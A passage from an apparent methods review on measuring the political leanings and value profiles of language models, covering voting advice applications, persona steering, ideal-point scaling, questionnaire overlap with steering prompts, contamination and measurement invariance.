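| **Match with military spending doubled** | | 8/12 = 67% | 9/12 = 75% | 4/12 = 33% |

Party A is the closest match until the model doubles military spending, which puts party B ahead although no answer has changed.

### What else can change the winner

The choice of statements matters just as much. If the application replaces the speed limit with an issue on which the model agrees with party B and disagrees with party A, then B wins by 80 per cent to 60. In *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection*, Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans (2009) simulated 500,000 sets of 36 statements with a random sample of Belgian voters and found that different sets favoured different parties.

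Some subjects are also harder to measure than others. *Matching voters to parties* compared the party positions in 13 applications from seven European countries with expert surveys and manifestos. The positions agreed well on the economy and on the general left-right scale, but less well on immigration and the environment.

Language models often decline to give a political opinion, and some researchers score these refusals as neutral. A model that often refuses may then seem to support whichever party is most often neutral. If the model in the example answers "neutral" to everything, it matches party B at 80 per cent, C at 60 and A at 50, because B is neutral most often. A refusal is closer to a skipped statement than to a neutral answer, since a party that answers "neutral" has taken an official position.

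The Wahl-O-Mat uses city-block distance, which adds up the gaps between answers. If one step separates "neutral" from either side, the model is two steps from party A and three from party B. Straight-line distance squares each gap before adding them and then takes the square root, so A's single two-step gap counts for more than B's three one-step gaps. The distances are then √4 = 2 for A and √3 ≈ 1.73 for B, which makes B closer. Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, applied different rules to the answers of users of StemWijzer, a popular Dutch application, and found that the advice depended strongly on the rule.

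The Swiss application smartvote, which matches voters with individual candidates, also uses city-block distance. Its standard questions have no neutral answer, so a model that hedges every answer still has to choose a side. smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) lists the scores as 100 for "yes", 75 for "rather yes", 25 for "rather no" and 0 for "no". The distance between "rather yes" and "rather no" is therefore twice the distance between "yes" and "rather yes".

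A percentage match also needs to be compared with what random answers would score. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a 50 per cent match is no evidence of resemblance, because a model that picks among the three answers at random averages (2 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1 point out of 2 when the party takes a side, and 1.33 points when the party is neutral.

### Steering a model towards a party

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) combined 11 editions of the Wahl-O-Mat from 2021 to 2023 into a set of 418 statements. They gave each statement ten times to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, scored refusals as neutral and weighted all statements equally. Every model's answers matched the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the Left better than they matched the conservative CDU/CSU, the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD.

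In May 2024 they repeated the test on ChatGPT-3.5 with personas of six party leaders in parliament. Each prompt gave the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education. The table shows the results for prompts that used "You are" to assign the persona.

| Persona's party | Match before | Match with persona | Gain (points) | Party with the largest gain | Closest party with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
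| SPD | 61.6% | 66.7% | 5.1 | Left (6.6) | Greens (68.2%) |
| CDU/CSU | 54.7% | 67.8% | 13.1 | CDU/CSU | CDU/CSU |
| Greens | 63.5% | 70.0% | 6.5 | Left (7.4) | Greens |
| FDP | 53.3% | 61.0% | 7.7 | FDP | FDP |
| Left | 58.8% | 65.4% | 6.6 | Left | Greens (67.1%) |
| AfD | 43.3% | 55.9% | 12.7 | AfD | CDU/CSU (63.8%) |

Batzner and colleagues conclude that agreement with the persona's own party rose the most in relative terms, but this holds for only four of the six personas. With the SPD and Green personas, agreement with the Left rose more, presumably because the three parties often give the same answers. The persona's own party was the closest match for only three personas.

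The AfD persona raised the model's match with the AfD by 12.7 points, one of the largest gains of any persona, but only to 55.9 per cent, which is not far above the baseline for random answers. Even with this persona, the model's answers matched the Christian Democrats most closely. Reporting only the gain or only the closest party would therefore misrepresent the persona's effect.

The answers shifted in much the same way when the prompt, instead of telling the model to play a role, introduced the user with "I am" and the politician's details. The Green match rose even more, from 63.5 to 73.0 per cent, while the CDU/CSU match rose less, to 63.4. Batzner and colleagues had expected the model to keep more of its original leanings in this version. A researcher who mentions a user's party in a prompt may therefore steer the model without meaning to.

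### Two studies of the 2025 election

Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, tested ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek R1 five times each on the 38 statements for the February 2025 federal election. They scored the answers using the official formula with double weighting. The average match was 79 per cent with the Greens, 77 with the SPD and 76 with the Left, compared with about 46 for the CDU/CSU and the FDP and 28 for the AfD.

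The baseline already included some steering, though. DeepSeek V3 called itself neutral until the researchers told it to "Assume the role of a voter", and they sometimes had to ask ChatGPT to behave like a human. ChatGPT's answers also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the CDU/CSU match and 12 for the Left. With 38 equally weighted statements, reversing one answer changes the match with a party that takes a side on that statement by 2.6 points, compared with 0.24 points with 418 statements. Detecting small effects of steering with a single edition of the Wahl-O-Mat therefore requires many repetitions.

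Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave the same statements to open models in German and English, with equal weights. They turned the party matches into one left–right score by dividing an imaginary parliament among five parties according to how well the model matched each one. If nᵢ is the number of seats for party i and pᵢ its place in the chamber, the score is

θ = Σpᵢnᵢ / Σnᵢ

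The scale assigns −1 to the Left, −0.5 to the SPD, 0 to the Greens, 0.5 to the CDU/CSU and 1 to the AfD. On average, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 9 per cent left of the centre, models with 32 billion were 14 per cent left, and larger models were 22 per cent left.

This score understates how far some models lean. The Greens sit in the middle of the chamber, so a model that matched only the Greens would score zero. Spreading the seats over all five parties also pulls the score toward zero. In Dormuth and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4o's match with the Left was about three times as high as its match with the AfD, yet allocating seats in proportion to its matches would give a score of only −0.22.

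Language also affected the number of neutral answers. One model, S1, answered "neutral" to 21 statements in German and to none in English. Exler and colleagues point out that neutral answers on the Wahl-O-Mat tend to match particular parties and do not indicate a centrist position.

A party persona can also fail because the model lacks accurate information about the party's positions. Dormuth and colleagues tested this by asking Wahl.Chat, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that retrieves passages from party manifestos, where five parties stood on the 38 statements. Its answers differed from the parties' official ones in 25 per cent of cases and were the exact opposite in 5.5 per cent. For example, the FDP had agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the FDP's support for climate-friendly technology that the party might oppose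 this.

### When the model chooses the party

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested a model's knowledge of the parties in another way, by giving Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters and asking it to recommend a party to each. Each voter had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and rated each issue's importance from 1 to 5. The study shows how a model places voters among parties without being given a formula, though it doesn't place the model itself.

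For comparison, Atkinson and Saproza calculated the fit between each voter and party as

fit = −Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢ the party's position according to an expert survey, and wᵢ the importance of the issue. The best fit is zero. Gemini recommended the same party as this formula to just under 70 per cent of voters. But it recommended the AfD to 29 per cent, compared with 19 per cent under the formula, and the Left to only 2 per cent, compared with 5. Most of the additional AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP. Gemini usually chose the right side of politics, then, but was less reliable about the party.

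Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, or it may have seen more text about the AfD in training. Atkinson and Saproza also suggest that it might use a directional rule, which favours parties that take the voter's side strongly. Suppose a voter is at 8 on an immigration scale where 6 is the middle and 11 is the most restrictive position, and two parties are at 8 and 11. A distance rule picks the party at 8. A directional rule multiplies the voter's distance from the middle by the party's, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the party at 8 and 2 × 5 = 10 for the party at 11, so it picks the party at 11. A language model could also favour the more extreme party when a researcher has it judge which party a steered model's answers resemble. If the researcher used a published formula instead, others could at least trace the result.

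### How votes become positions

Matching formulas give every statement the same weight unless the user changes it. Ideal-point models instead estimate from the votes how much each one reveals about a person's politics. In a common version, the probability that someone votes for a bill is

P(yes) = Φ(βx − α)

Here x is the person's position, or ideal point. The size of β shows how sharply the bill divides the two ends of the axis, and the sign of β shows which end supports the bill. A higher α makes a yes vote less likely for everyone. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: Φ(−1) is 0.16, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84.

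Take two invented bills on an axis where positive numbers mean conservative:

| Bill | β | α | P(yes) at x = −1 | P(yes) at x = 0 | P(yes) at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax cut | 2 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Background checks for gun buyers | −1 | −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

Both bills have an even chance of a yes vote at x = α/β = 0.5, but support for the tax cut changes much more sharply around that point.

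In practice, researchers know only the votes and estimate everything else by finding the values that make those votes most probable. If these two bills are already on the scale, someone who votes for both is most likely at about 0.8, and someone who votes against both at about 0.2. A vote for the tax cut and against background checks becomes more probable the further right the person is, so no single position is most likely. To place this person, the researcher needs votes on more bills or an assumption about how people are spread along the axis.

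The votes alone don't determine the axis either. Adding 5 to every position and 5β to every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does doubling every position and halving every β, or reversing the signs of both. *Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023), which uses a logistic curve instead of Φ, fixes the zero point and the unit by assuming that positions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The direction must be set separately, for example by giving a known conservative a positive score. A score of zero therefore means average for this group, not politically neutral. If the group changes, a model's score can change even though its votes have not.

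### Placing outsiders among legislators

To put a model on a scale built from legislators' votes, a researcher has to assume that β and α are the same for models and legislators, which is the measurement invariance condition again. Suppose conservatives propose a bill to support small businesses, and liberals vote against it because one clause weakens employment law. Among legislators, a yes vote is then a sign of conservatism. A model that has read only a short description may vote yes because helping small businesses sounds reasonable, and its estimated position will move to the right. Legislators also know who proposed a bill and what their party leaders want.

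Political scientists had the same difficulty when they compared different groups of people. Michael Bailey put presidents, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices on one scale by treating the politicians' public statements on cases as votes. Others put citizens and legislators on one scale by asking citizens about bills that Congress had voted on. Stephen Jessee warned that the larger group can dominate such a scale, so that legislators are placed on an axis that mostly describes which opinions citizens tend to hold together. Jeffrey Lewis and Chris Tausanovitch tested the assumption that the shared questions work the same way for citizens and legislators, and found evidence against it, so the same answer may not mean the same thing from both groups.

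Estimating β and α from the human votes alone, then using them to place the models, solves Jessee's problem because the models' responses can't change the axis. But a model may still interpret a bill differently from the people who voted on it, which is the problem Lewis and Tausanovitch raised.

### Models in Congress, in court and in the electorate

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, placed 43 models among members of the US House of Representatives, Supreme Court justices and American voters. For each comparison, they told the models to pretend to be someone from that group.

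| Human group | Votes or questions | Where the models landed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,327 members of Congress since 2007 | 1,221 floor votes | Mostly between the parties on the main axis |
| 16 justices since 2006 | 1,749 cases | All to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, both moderate conservatives |
| 60,000 voters in a 2022 survey | 46 policy questions | All on the Democratic side, some further left than the average strong Democrat |

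For Congress, Aldahoul and colleagues used W-NOMINATE, a related scaling method, with two dimensions. They conclude that the models are moderate on the main, partisan axis but liberal on the second, which political scientists usually link to civil rights and social justice. The conclusion about the second axis is hard to check because they describe its upper end as conservative, yet place most models both above the Republicans and on the liberal side. Democrats and Republicans also overlap considerably on this axis, so it separates known liberals from known conservatives less clearly than the main axis does.

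The order of the models changed between the comparisons. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when compared with members of Congress and among the most liberal when compared with voters. The reverse was true of Phi 3.5 MoE. If the three scales measured the same leaning, the models should have ranked in roughly the same order on each, even if the human groups had different averages.

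The court scale also has the problem Jessee described. It combines 16 justices with 40 models, so the models outnumber the people who are supposed to define it. Aldahoul and colleagues fixed its direction by giving the conservative Antonin Scalia a positive score and the liberal Ruth Bader Ginsburg a negative one, but the models' votes can still influence which cases count as ideological.

### Why an inconsistent voter looks moderate

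A voter can score in the centre by holding moderate views on every issue, by having no real opinions and answering more or less at random, or by holding strong views that cancel out. According to Aldahoul and colleagues, political scientists disagree about which is most common. One group concluded that most apparent moderates hold centrist views, and another replied that this conclusion came from the statistical model and that a mixture of strong views is more typical.

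The three kinds of voter are especially hard to tell apart when the only possible answers are "support" and "oppose". Someone who slightly prefers the liberal side on half the questions and the conservative side on the other half gives the same answers as someone with strong but conflicting opinions. In the example with two bills, people who voted for both or against both were placed near the point where the bills divide opinion, whatever their reasons.

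Aldahoul and colleagues measure inconsistency by scoring each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and calculating the variance of a respondent's answers. The median voter had a variance of 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models 0.60. They conclude that the models are about as consistent as strong partisans. But the square of every answer is 1, so if m is the respondent's average answer,

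variance = 1 − m²

The variance therefore depends only on how far the average is from zero. A thoughtful centrist, a person with strong conflicting views and a model that answers at random all get a variance of 1 if they give equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers. The finding that models are as consistent as strong partisans means only that their answers lean to one side about as heavily.

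By the same formula, a variance of 0.60 corresponds to about 82 per cent of answers on one side, and 0.79 to about 73 per cent. For votes on bills and court cases, Aldahoul and colleagues scored the models by whether they sided with the Republican or the Democratic majority. The median variance was 0.66 for bills, a split of about 79 to 21, and 0.99 for court cases, a split of about 55 to 45. They describe both splits as almost even, but that fits only the court cases. They suggest that the models' votes scatter because the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. Some models may therefore look moderate among legislators or justices partly because they did not identify the conservative side.

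Scores for separate issues are more informative. Mistral Large took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. This balance was not typical. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar contrast when they replayed the opening questions of 883 real political conversations. Three language models judged whether each reply was liberal, neutral or conservative.

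| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 replies | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points |

The two models have almost the same overall lean, but Grok took sides much more often. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, so small differences between models mean little. Still, a researcher who steers a model towards the centre needs to know how often it takes sides, which the overall lean doesn't show.

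A model can appear centrist because of the order of the answer options. The base version of Mistral Nemo always chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first, so its answers would be perfectly balanced when averaged over both orders. Aldahoul and colleagues excluded it for this reason. Three other base models mostly landed near the centre, while the versions trained to follow instructions were close to strong Democrats.

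### From parliamentary motions to an expert map

Expert surveys place parties on an economic axis and a cultural one, but they don't cover language models. To place models as well, Chen and colleagues used votes on 2,701 parliamentary motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the arguments from each motion, leaving only the request, and told the models to vote for or against it. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

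A method called partial least squares regression then turned the votes into coordinates. A vote for a motion counts as 1 and a vote against as −1, and each coordinate is a weighted sum:

coordinate = c + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + bₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vote on motion i and bᵢ its weight. Chen and colleagues set the weights so that the parties' votes reproduce the experts' ratings of those parties. They used only parties to do this, so adding a model doesn't change the map. When they left out each party in turn and predicted its ratings from its votes, the predictions accounted for 81 to 97 per cent of the variation between parties.

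This is good evidence that the map works for parties, but a model may combine votes in ways that no party does. Each country has at most 15 parties and thousands of motions, so many sets of weights would reproduce the parties' ratings equally well. Those sets could still place a model with an unusual voting record in different positions. Votes with no consistent political direction would also tend to cancel out and leave the model near the middle.

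The Dutch results look as if this might have happened. On scales from 0 to 10, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis and 5 to 6 on the cultural axis, where 10 is the most traditional. Progressive Dutch parties such as D66 and Volt score only 1 to 2 on the cultural axis. Chen and colleagues describe the models as culturally liberal across the three countries. That description fits Norway, where the models were closer to the progressive parties, but not these Dutch figures.

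In Spain, the models formed a nearly straight diagonal line between the moderate left and the centre. This could happen if the models differed mainly in one respect, such as how often they vote in favour, rather than in their views on separate issues.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence for the leftward lean that doesn't depend on the map. They counted how often each model voted with each party, and in all three countries the models agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Most of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and newer, larger ones may vote more consistently. Putting random votes through the same weights would show how much of the Dutch models' apparent moderation comes from votes that cancel out.

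## Does a steered model score well because the prompt repeats the test?

The personas in Batzner and colleagues' study named a politician and a party but contained none of the Wahl-O-Mat's statements. Prompts that steer a model towards values are often worded much more like the test. If a prompt describes someone who never annoys anyone, and the model then rates how much it resembles a person described in the same words, a high score may show only that the model can match two sentences.

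When the prompt repeats the test, the score shows whether the model follows the prompt, but it is misleading as a sign of how the model will respond to anything else, such as a user's request for advice.

### Four degrees of overlap

One PVQ-RR item for conformity towards other people is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone." Steering prompts can overlap with this item to different degrees.

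| Overlap | Example of a prompt | What the model has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | "It is important to you never to annoy anyone." | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | "You make sure you never upset or annoy others." | That the two sentences mean much the same |
| Name of the construct | "You value conformity." | That avoiding annoyance is a form of conformity |
| Demographic description | "You are a woman of 80 who left school early." | Whether such people tend to value conformity |

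Prompts further down the table leave more of the answer for the model to supply, so a rise in the score is stronger evidence of a wider change.

Repeating a single test item in the prompt can raise a value's score substantially. Suppose a model answers 3 to all three items for a value, and a prompt that repeats one of them raises that answer to 6. The value's score rises from 3 to (6 + 3 + 3)/3 = 4, although the other two answers have not changed. If the prompt repeats m of a value's n items and raises each of those answers by d, the score rises by md/n. Raising one answer by 3 points would therefore add 1.5 points to a score based on two items, as for most values on the PVQ-21, and 0.5 points to a score based on six, as on the MFQ-30.

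Centring removes little of the gain, because the average over all 57 items rises by only 3/57 ≈ 0.05, which leaves 0.95. In the human data that Rozen and colleagues used for comparison, the centred averages run from −1.40 for power over people to 0.79 for caring. A gain of 0.95 would raise achievement from 0.08 to 1.03 and move it from tenth place to first.

### The anchor phrases beside the questionnaire

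Rozen and colleagues got their most human-like maps with value anchors from the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, another questionnaire for Schwartz's values, which describes each value in a short phrase. They say the anchors refer to the same values as the PVQ-RR but not directly to its items. The table compares five of the anchors with PVQ-RR items for the same value.

| Value | Anchor in the prompt | PVQ-RR item ("It is important to him…") | Overlap |
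|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity towards other people | "making sure you never upset or annoy others" | "never to annoy anyone" | Almost the same sentence |
| Caring | "helping and caring for the wellbeing of those who are close" | "to take care of people he is close to" | Close paraphrase |
| Self-direction in thought | "developing your own original ideas and opinions" | "to form his views independently" | Paraphrase |
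| Hedonism | "taking advantage of every opportunity to enjoy life's pleasures" | "to have a good time" | Paraphrase, but stronger |
| Societal security | "living in a safe and stable society" | "to have a strong state that can defend its citizens" | Same subject, different claim |

None of the five anchors copies its item word for word, so the researchers' statement is defensible in a narrow sense. But a model needs very little inference to get from the first four anchors to a high answer. Only the last anchor differs substantially from its item, since a person can want a safe society without wanting a strong state. Each value has two more items, which may be closer to the anchor or further from it.

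For narrow values, some overlap between the prompt and the test is hard to avoid. The anchor for nature is "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution", and any item that measures concern for nature has to cover something similar. The same is true of conformity to rules, whose anchor is "obeying all rules and laws". A broader value such as achievement can take many forms, so a researcher could more easily write a prompt about one form and test another.

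The list of anchors also seems to swap two entries. It gives "having the authority to get others to do what you want" for power over resources, and the phrase about money and possessions for power over people. If the experiment used the same labels, the researchers scored each of these anchors for the wrong value.

### Values that the prompt did not name

Repeating the test in the prompt can't explain the whole result, because each prompt described only one value and the scores for the other 18 also moved, roughly following the order of the values around the circle.

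A short calculation shows what pure repetition would have produced. Suppose each anchor raises its own value by d and leaves the rest alone, and all 19 anchors appear equally often. Each value then has a variance of 18d²/361 across the runs. Two values never rise together, so their covariance is −d²/361. The correlation between any two values is

r = −1/18 ≈ −0.06

This is the same for neighbours as for opposites, so scaling would recover no order. Centring doesn't change this, because it lowers every score in a run by the same amount. Copying alone therefore can't explain the circle in the anchored runs.

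Movement in the values the prompt doesn't name could still come from similarities in word meaning. The anchor for caring mentions "helping and caring", and the one for concern for all people mentions "caring and seeking justice". Such similarities could be enough, as Pellert and colleagues' embeddings showed, so the movement rules out only the most direct repetition of the prompt.

### How two studies limited the overlap

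Andersen and Dichas wrote three personas of ordinary Norwegians and excluded one from their claims about resemblance. The excluded persona gave somewhat more weight to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity, "as research on Norwegian voters shows" (translated from Norwegian). This gives the model the order its scores should follow, which is even more direct than repeating an item. The persona they used instead names no moral foundation. But they designed it with the same Norwegian sample in mind that they later scored it against, and they acknowledge that they had no second sample to test it on.

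The personas behind Andersen and Dichas's differences of 20 to 33 points overlap much more with the questionnaire. They use these personas only to check that a model responds to prompts at all. One persona describes loyalty to family and community and respect for institutions and traditions, so it nearly names two of the three binding foundations. It doesn't mention purity, the third, so purity scores could test whether the effect extends beyond the values in the prompt. But the published difference averages all three foundations, so it doesn't show whether purity rose.

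Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a harder problem, because their prompts name the target values openly. For each request for advice, a classifier gives every value v a relevance rᵥ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The method multiplies this by the user's centred score uᵥ,

sᵥ = uᵥrᵥ

and picks the two values with the highest products. A user might score +1.0 for caring and +0.8 for achievement. If caring is partly relevant to the question and achievement is central, the products are 0.5 and 0.8, so achievement comes first. The prompt then gives the names and definitions of both targets, along with up to two relevant values that matter less to this user than their average.

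Poole and Jahanbakhsh told the model not to mention those names in its advice, to prevent it from scoring well by repeating them. They also told the judge, the language model that rates the advice, that "a concept name can never increase the score by itself". Advice that says it supports benevolence should get a 1 or 2 out of 6 unless it recommends helping someone. The final test used 132 scenarios that they had not used for training or for choosing the settings.

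These precautions deal with repeated names better than with repeated definitions. The judge works from definitions of the same values that the steering prompt defines, so advice that rephrases a definition could still score well. Stronger evidence comes from the models that Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered by training alone, with no value words in the prompt. These models' advice matched the user's order of values about as well as the prompted model's advice did (rank correlations of 0.377 and 0.372, compared with 0.131 without steering). The effect therefore does not require value words in the prompt. But the training examples came from the same set of generated scenarios as the test, so some of the overlap may have moved from the prompt into the training data.

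Poole and Jahanbakhsh also had 51 people rate how strongly pieces of advice expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Ratings for the targeted values rose slightly, from 4.44 without steering to 4.62 with the prompt, so human readers could see the change. Ratings stayed at about 4.0 for other relevant values and about 3.2 for irrelevant ones. However, the other relevant values include both neighbours and opposites of the target, so rises and falls among them may have cancelled out.

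The rank correlation may depend heavily on the values named in the prompt, since it covers only values relevant to the question and the prompt can name up to four of those. Removing the lower-priority values from the prompt reduced the correlation from 0.363 to 0.295. Recalculating it without any of the named values would show how far the steering spreads to values the prompt doesn't name.

### Do models already know the questionnaires?

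If a model has memorised a questionnaire, even a prompt that only names a construct, such as "benevolence", might make it recall the items, and so work like a prompt that repeats them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for such memorisation on four questionnaires, including the PVQ-40 and the MFQ-30. The table gives the average results for these two.

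| Task | PVQ-40 | MFQ-30 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity to the original) | 0.37 | 0.17 | A plain definition of the construct: 0.41 and 0.30 |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 57% | 35% | Tenth percentile of the models: 41% and 25% |
| Say which construct an item measures (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.95 | Guessing: 0.1 and 0.2 |
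| Choose the answer that gives a requested score (average error in points) | 0.35 | 0.68 | Guessing: 2.17 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-40 is strongly contaminated, meaning that it was in the models' training data. The first task gives little support for this, because the models' attempts were on average no closer to the real items than a definition of the value would be. But a model that had memorized the items without their numbers would also fail this task. The missing-keyword results are hard to interpret without a comparison model that was certainly not trained on the questionnaire, because a model could fill in some of the keywords by guessing. The last two tasks include the full item in the prompt, so a model can succeed at them using the prompt alone.

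Some models can reproduce more of the test text than the average suggests. GPT-5 filled in 88 per cent of the keywords on the PVQ-40 and 81 per cent on the MFQ-30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 97 per cent of requests to reproduce MFQ items, but its few answers were almost exact.

For steering, whether a model can recognise what an item measures may matter more than whether it has memorised the item. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote items to make what they measure less obvious. On a personality questionnaire, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They then measured the share of variation in a model's answers that depended on which construct an item belonged to. Across eight models, this share fell from 49 to 24 per cent on the personality questionnaire.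 On the PVQ-40 it fell from 53 to 43 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

The result for values may be weaker because the models could still identify most of the values after the rewriting (their recognition score fell only from 0.70 to 0.63). A comparison of four models before and after instruction training gives clearer evidence, as training raised the share from 42 to 61 per cent on the original PVQ-40 items but left it at about 45 per cent on the rewritten ones. Models trained to follow instructions seem to respond more strongly to a value when the item makes it easy to recognise, which is a reason to test a steered model with reworded items as well.

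### Separating an echo from a wider change

One experiment can combine several checks. In this invented example, the prompt repeats one of the three items for caring and tells the model to answer as a person who fits it. The control prompt contains the same item but doesn't ask the model to answer as that person. It might say that the item appeared in a survey and tell the model to answer for itself.

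| Average answer | No added prompt | Control prompt | Steering prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Two held-out items for caring | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Neighbouring values | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Opposite values | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The ordinary score for caring rises from 3 to (6 + 4 + 4)/3 ≈ 4.67, a gain of 1.67 points. Without the repeated item, the gain is 1.0. The control prompt accounts for 0.2 of that. The remaining 0.8 points, about half the ordinary gain, are the effect of asking the model to adopt the value. Repeating the experiment with each of the three items in the prompt in turn prevents one unusual item from determining the result.

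The control sentence should not appear to describe the user's own values, because the model may then adapt its answers to the user, as seemed to happen in Batzner and colleagues' study.

Held-out items are also a limited test, because a questionnaire's items for one value resemble each other by design. Scores on values the prompt doesn't name test for a wider change, provided that the researcher reports raw scores for neighbouring and opposing values separately. If the prompt merely makes the model more agreeable, scores for both groups will rise.

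A second instrument with different vocabulary and format is a stricter check. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), models trained towards a personality trait did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but worse when they had to write responses to situations. Song and colleagues found a larger gap with prompts that gave only a person's gender, age, politics or education. They compared the resulting shifts in ten values with differences between real groups of people, using a measure that is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for no relation and −1 for the opposite. The average was 0.60 on the PVQ-40, but −0.03 when they measured the probability the models assigned to prepared replies to real users' questions. So a questionnaire score can overstate how much steering affects other responses, even when the prompt shares no wording with the test.

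If steering doesn't change a model's results on a second measure, that doesn't prove the first score came from the prompt repeating the test, because the second measure may be insensitive. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports almost no visible effect of activation steering on open-ended answers, but some of the prompts were factual questions, such as what the primary colours are, which leave little room for personality. Song and colleagues tested their prepared replies on people and found that participants' questionnaire scores predicted which replies they judged closest to their own thinking. Choices among these replies can therefore reflect differences in values, at least between humans.

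## Do the items work the same way in people and in steered models?

Even when a steering prompt shares no wording with the test, the same score may mean different things for a model and a person. Suppose both give 5 out of 6 to a portrait of someone who takes care of the people close to him. The person's answer may depend on how much they do for their own family, while the model's may depend mostly on whether the portrait sounds likeable. The item would then relate to caring differently for the person than for the model, which violates measurement invariance.

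### One equation and three levels

Psychometricians usually describe the answer to a single item as

x = τ + λξ + ε

Here x is the answer and ξ is the respondent's level of the construct, such as caring. The intercept τ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, the loading λ is how many points the answer rises for each unit of ξ, and ε is noise.

Suppose a person and a steered model both average 4.5 on an item. If the item's intercept τ is 3 and its loading λ is 1 for people, the person's level on the construct is (4.5 − 3)/1 = 1.5. If τ is 4 and λ is 0.5 for the model, its level is (4.5 − 4)/0.5 = 1, so the person has more of the construct despite the equal scores. A half-point rise in the score would also correspond to a rise of half a unit in the construct for the person, but a whole unit for the model.

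The three levels of invariance from the research on Schwartz's values can be stated in terms of this equation. Each level adds a requirement to the previous one and permits more comparisons.

| Level | What must match | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | Whether the same constructs appear in both groups |
| Metric | Also the loadings, λ | Changes within each group, and how the construct relates to other things |
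| Scalar | Also the intercepts, τ | The groups' averages |

We can therefore say that a model has reached the Norwegian average only if scalar invariance holds. With metric invariance alone, we can still say that steering moved the model by an amount equal to the gap between two groups of Norwegians, provided that steering did not change the intercepts.

The scalar requirement has a weaker version. According to *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), comparing raw averages requires equal intercepts on every item, but researchers can compare estimated averages of ξ if at least two items per construct have equal intercepts. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition that also requires the noise to match. A model with almost no randomness in its answers would fail this stricter test, although the missing noise doesn't bias its average.

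### What the test can miss

Researchers can't observe ξ directly, so they check whether several items imply the same level. Suppose two items for caring each have a loading of 1 in people, with intercepts of 3 and 2. If a model averages 3.5 on both, the first item implies a level of 0.5 and the second a level of 1.5. Because these levels differ, at least one item must work differently in the model than in people.

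If the model averages 4 and 3 instead, both items imply a level of 1, and the model passes. But its real level could be 0.5, and a habit of choosing high numbers could be adding half a point to each answer. A bias that shifts all the items equally looks like a higher level of the construct. Reverse-keyed items would expose it, but the Portrait Values Questionnaire and the MFQ-2 have none. Even scalar invariance on these questionnaires therefore wouldn't rule out response bias.

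Steering can also change how the items work. In the Norwegian study by Andersen and Dichas, one model mostly failed the attention checks on the reversed scale until it had a persona. A model that ignores the content of the items has loadings near zero, so the persona probably changed the loadings as well as the scores. A complete test therefore compares the steered model with both people and its unsteered version.

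### Who is the respondent?

Researchers estimate loadings from correlations between items across many respondents. For a language model, the respondents could be repeated runs of one prompt, different personas or different models.

Repeating the same prompt is the simplest way to get more completed questionnaires, but they differ mostly at random. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that without personas, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. They created variation by fixing the answer to the first question and letting the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation.

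If the items are in separate conversations, repeated runs can't produce meaningful correlations at all. Suppose a researcher asks one item in 100 conversations and another item in 100 more. The seventeenth answer to the first item has no special connection with the seventeenth answer to the second, so the researcher could shuffle either list without losing anything. A persona provides the missing link:

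covariance of two items = covariance between the personas' average answers + average covariance within a persona

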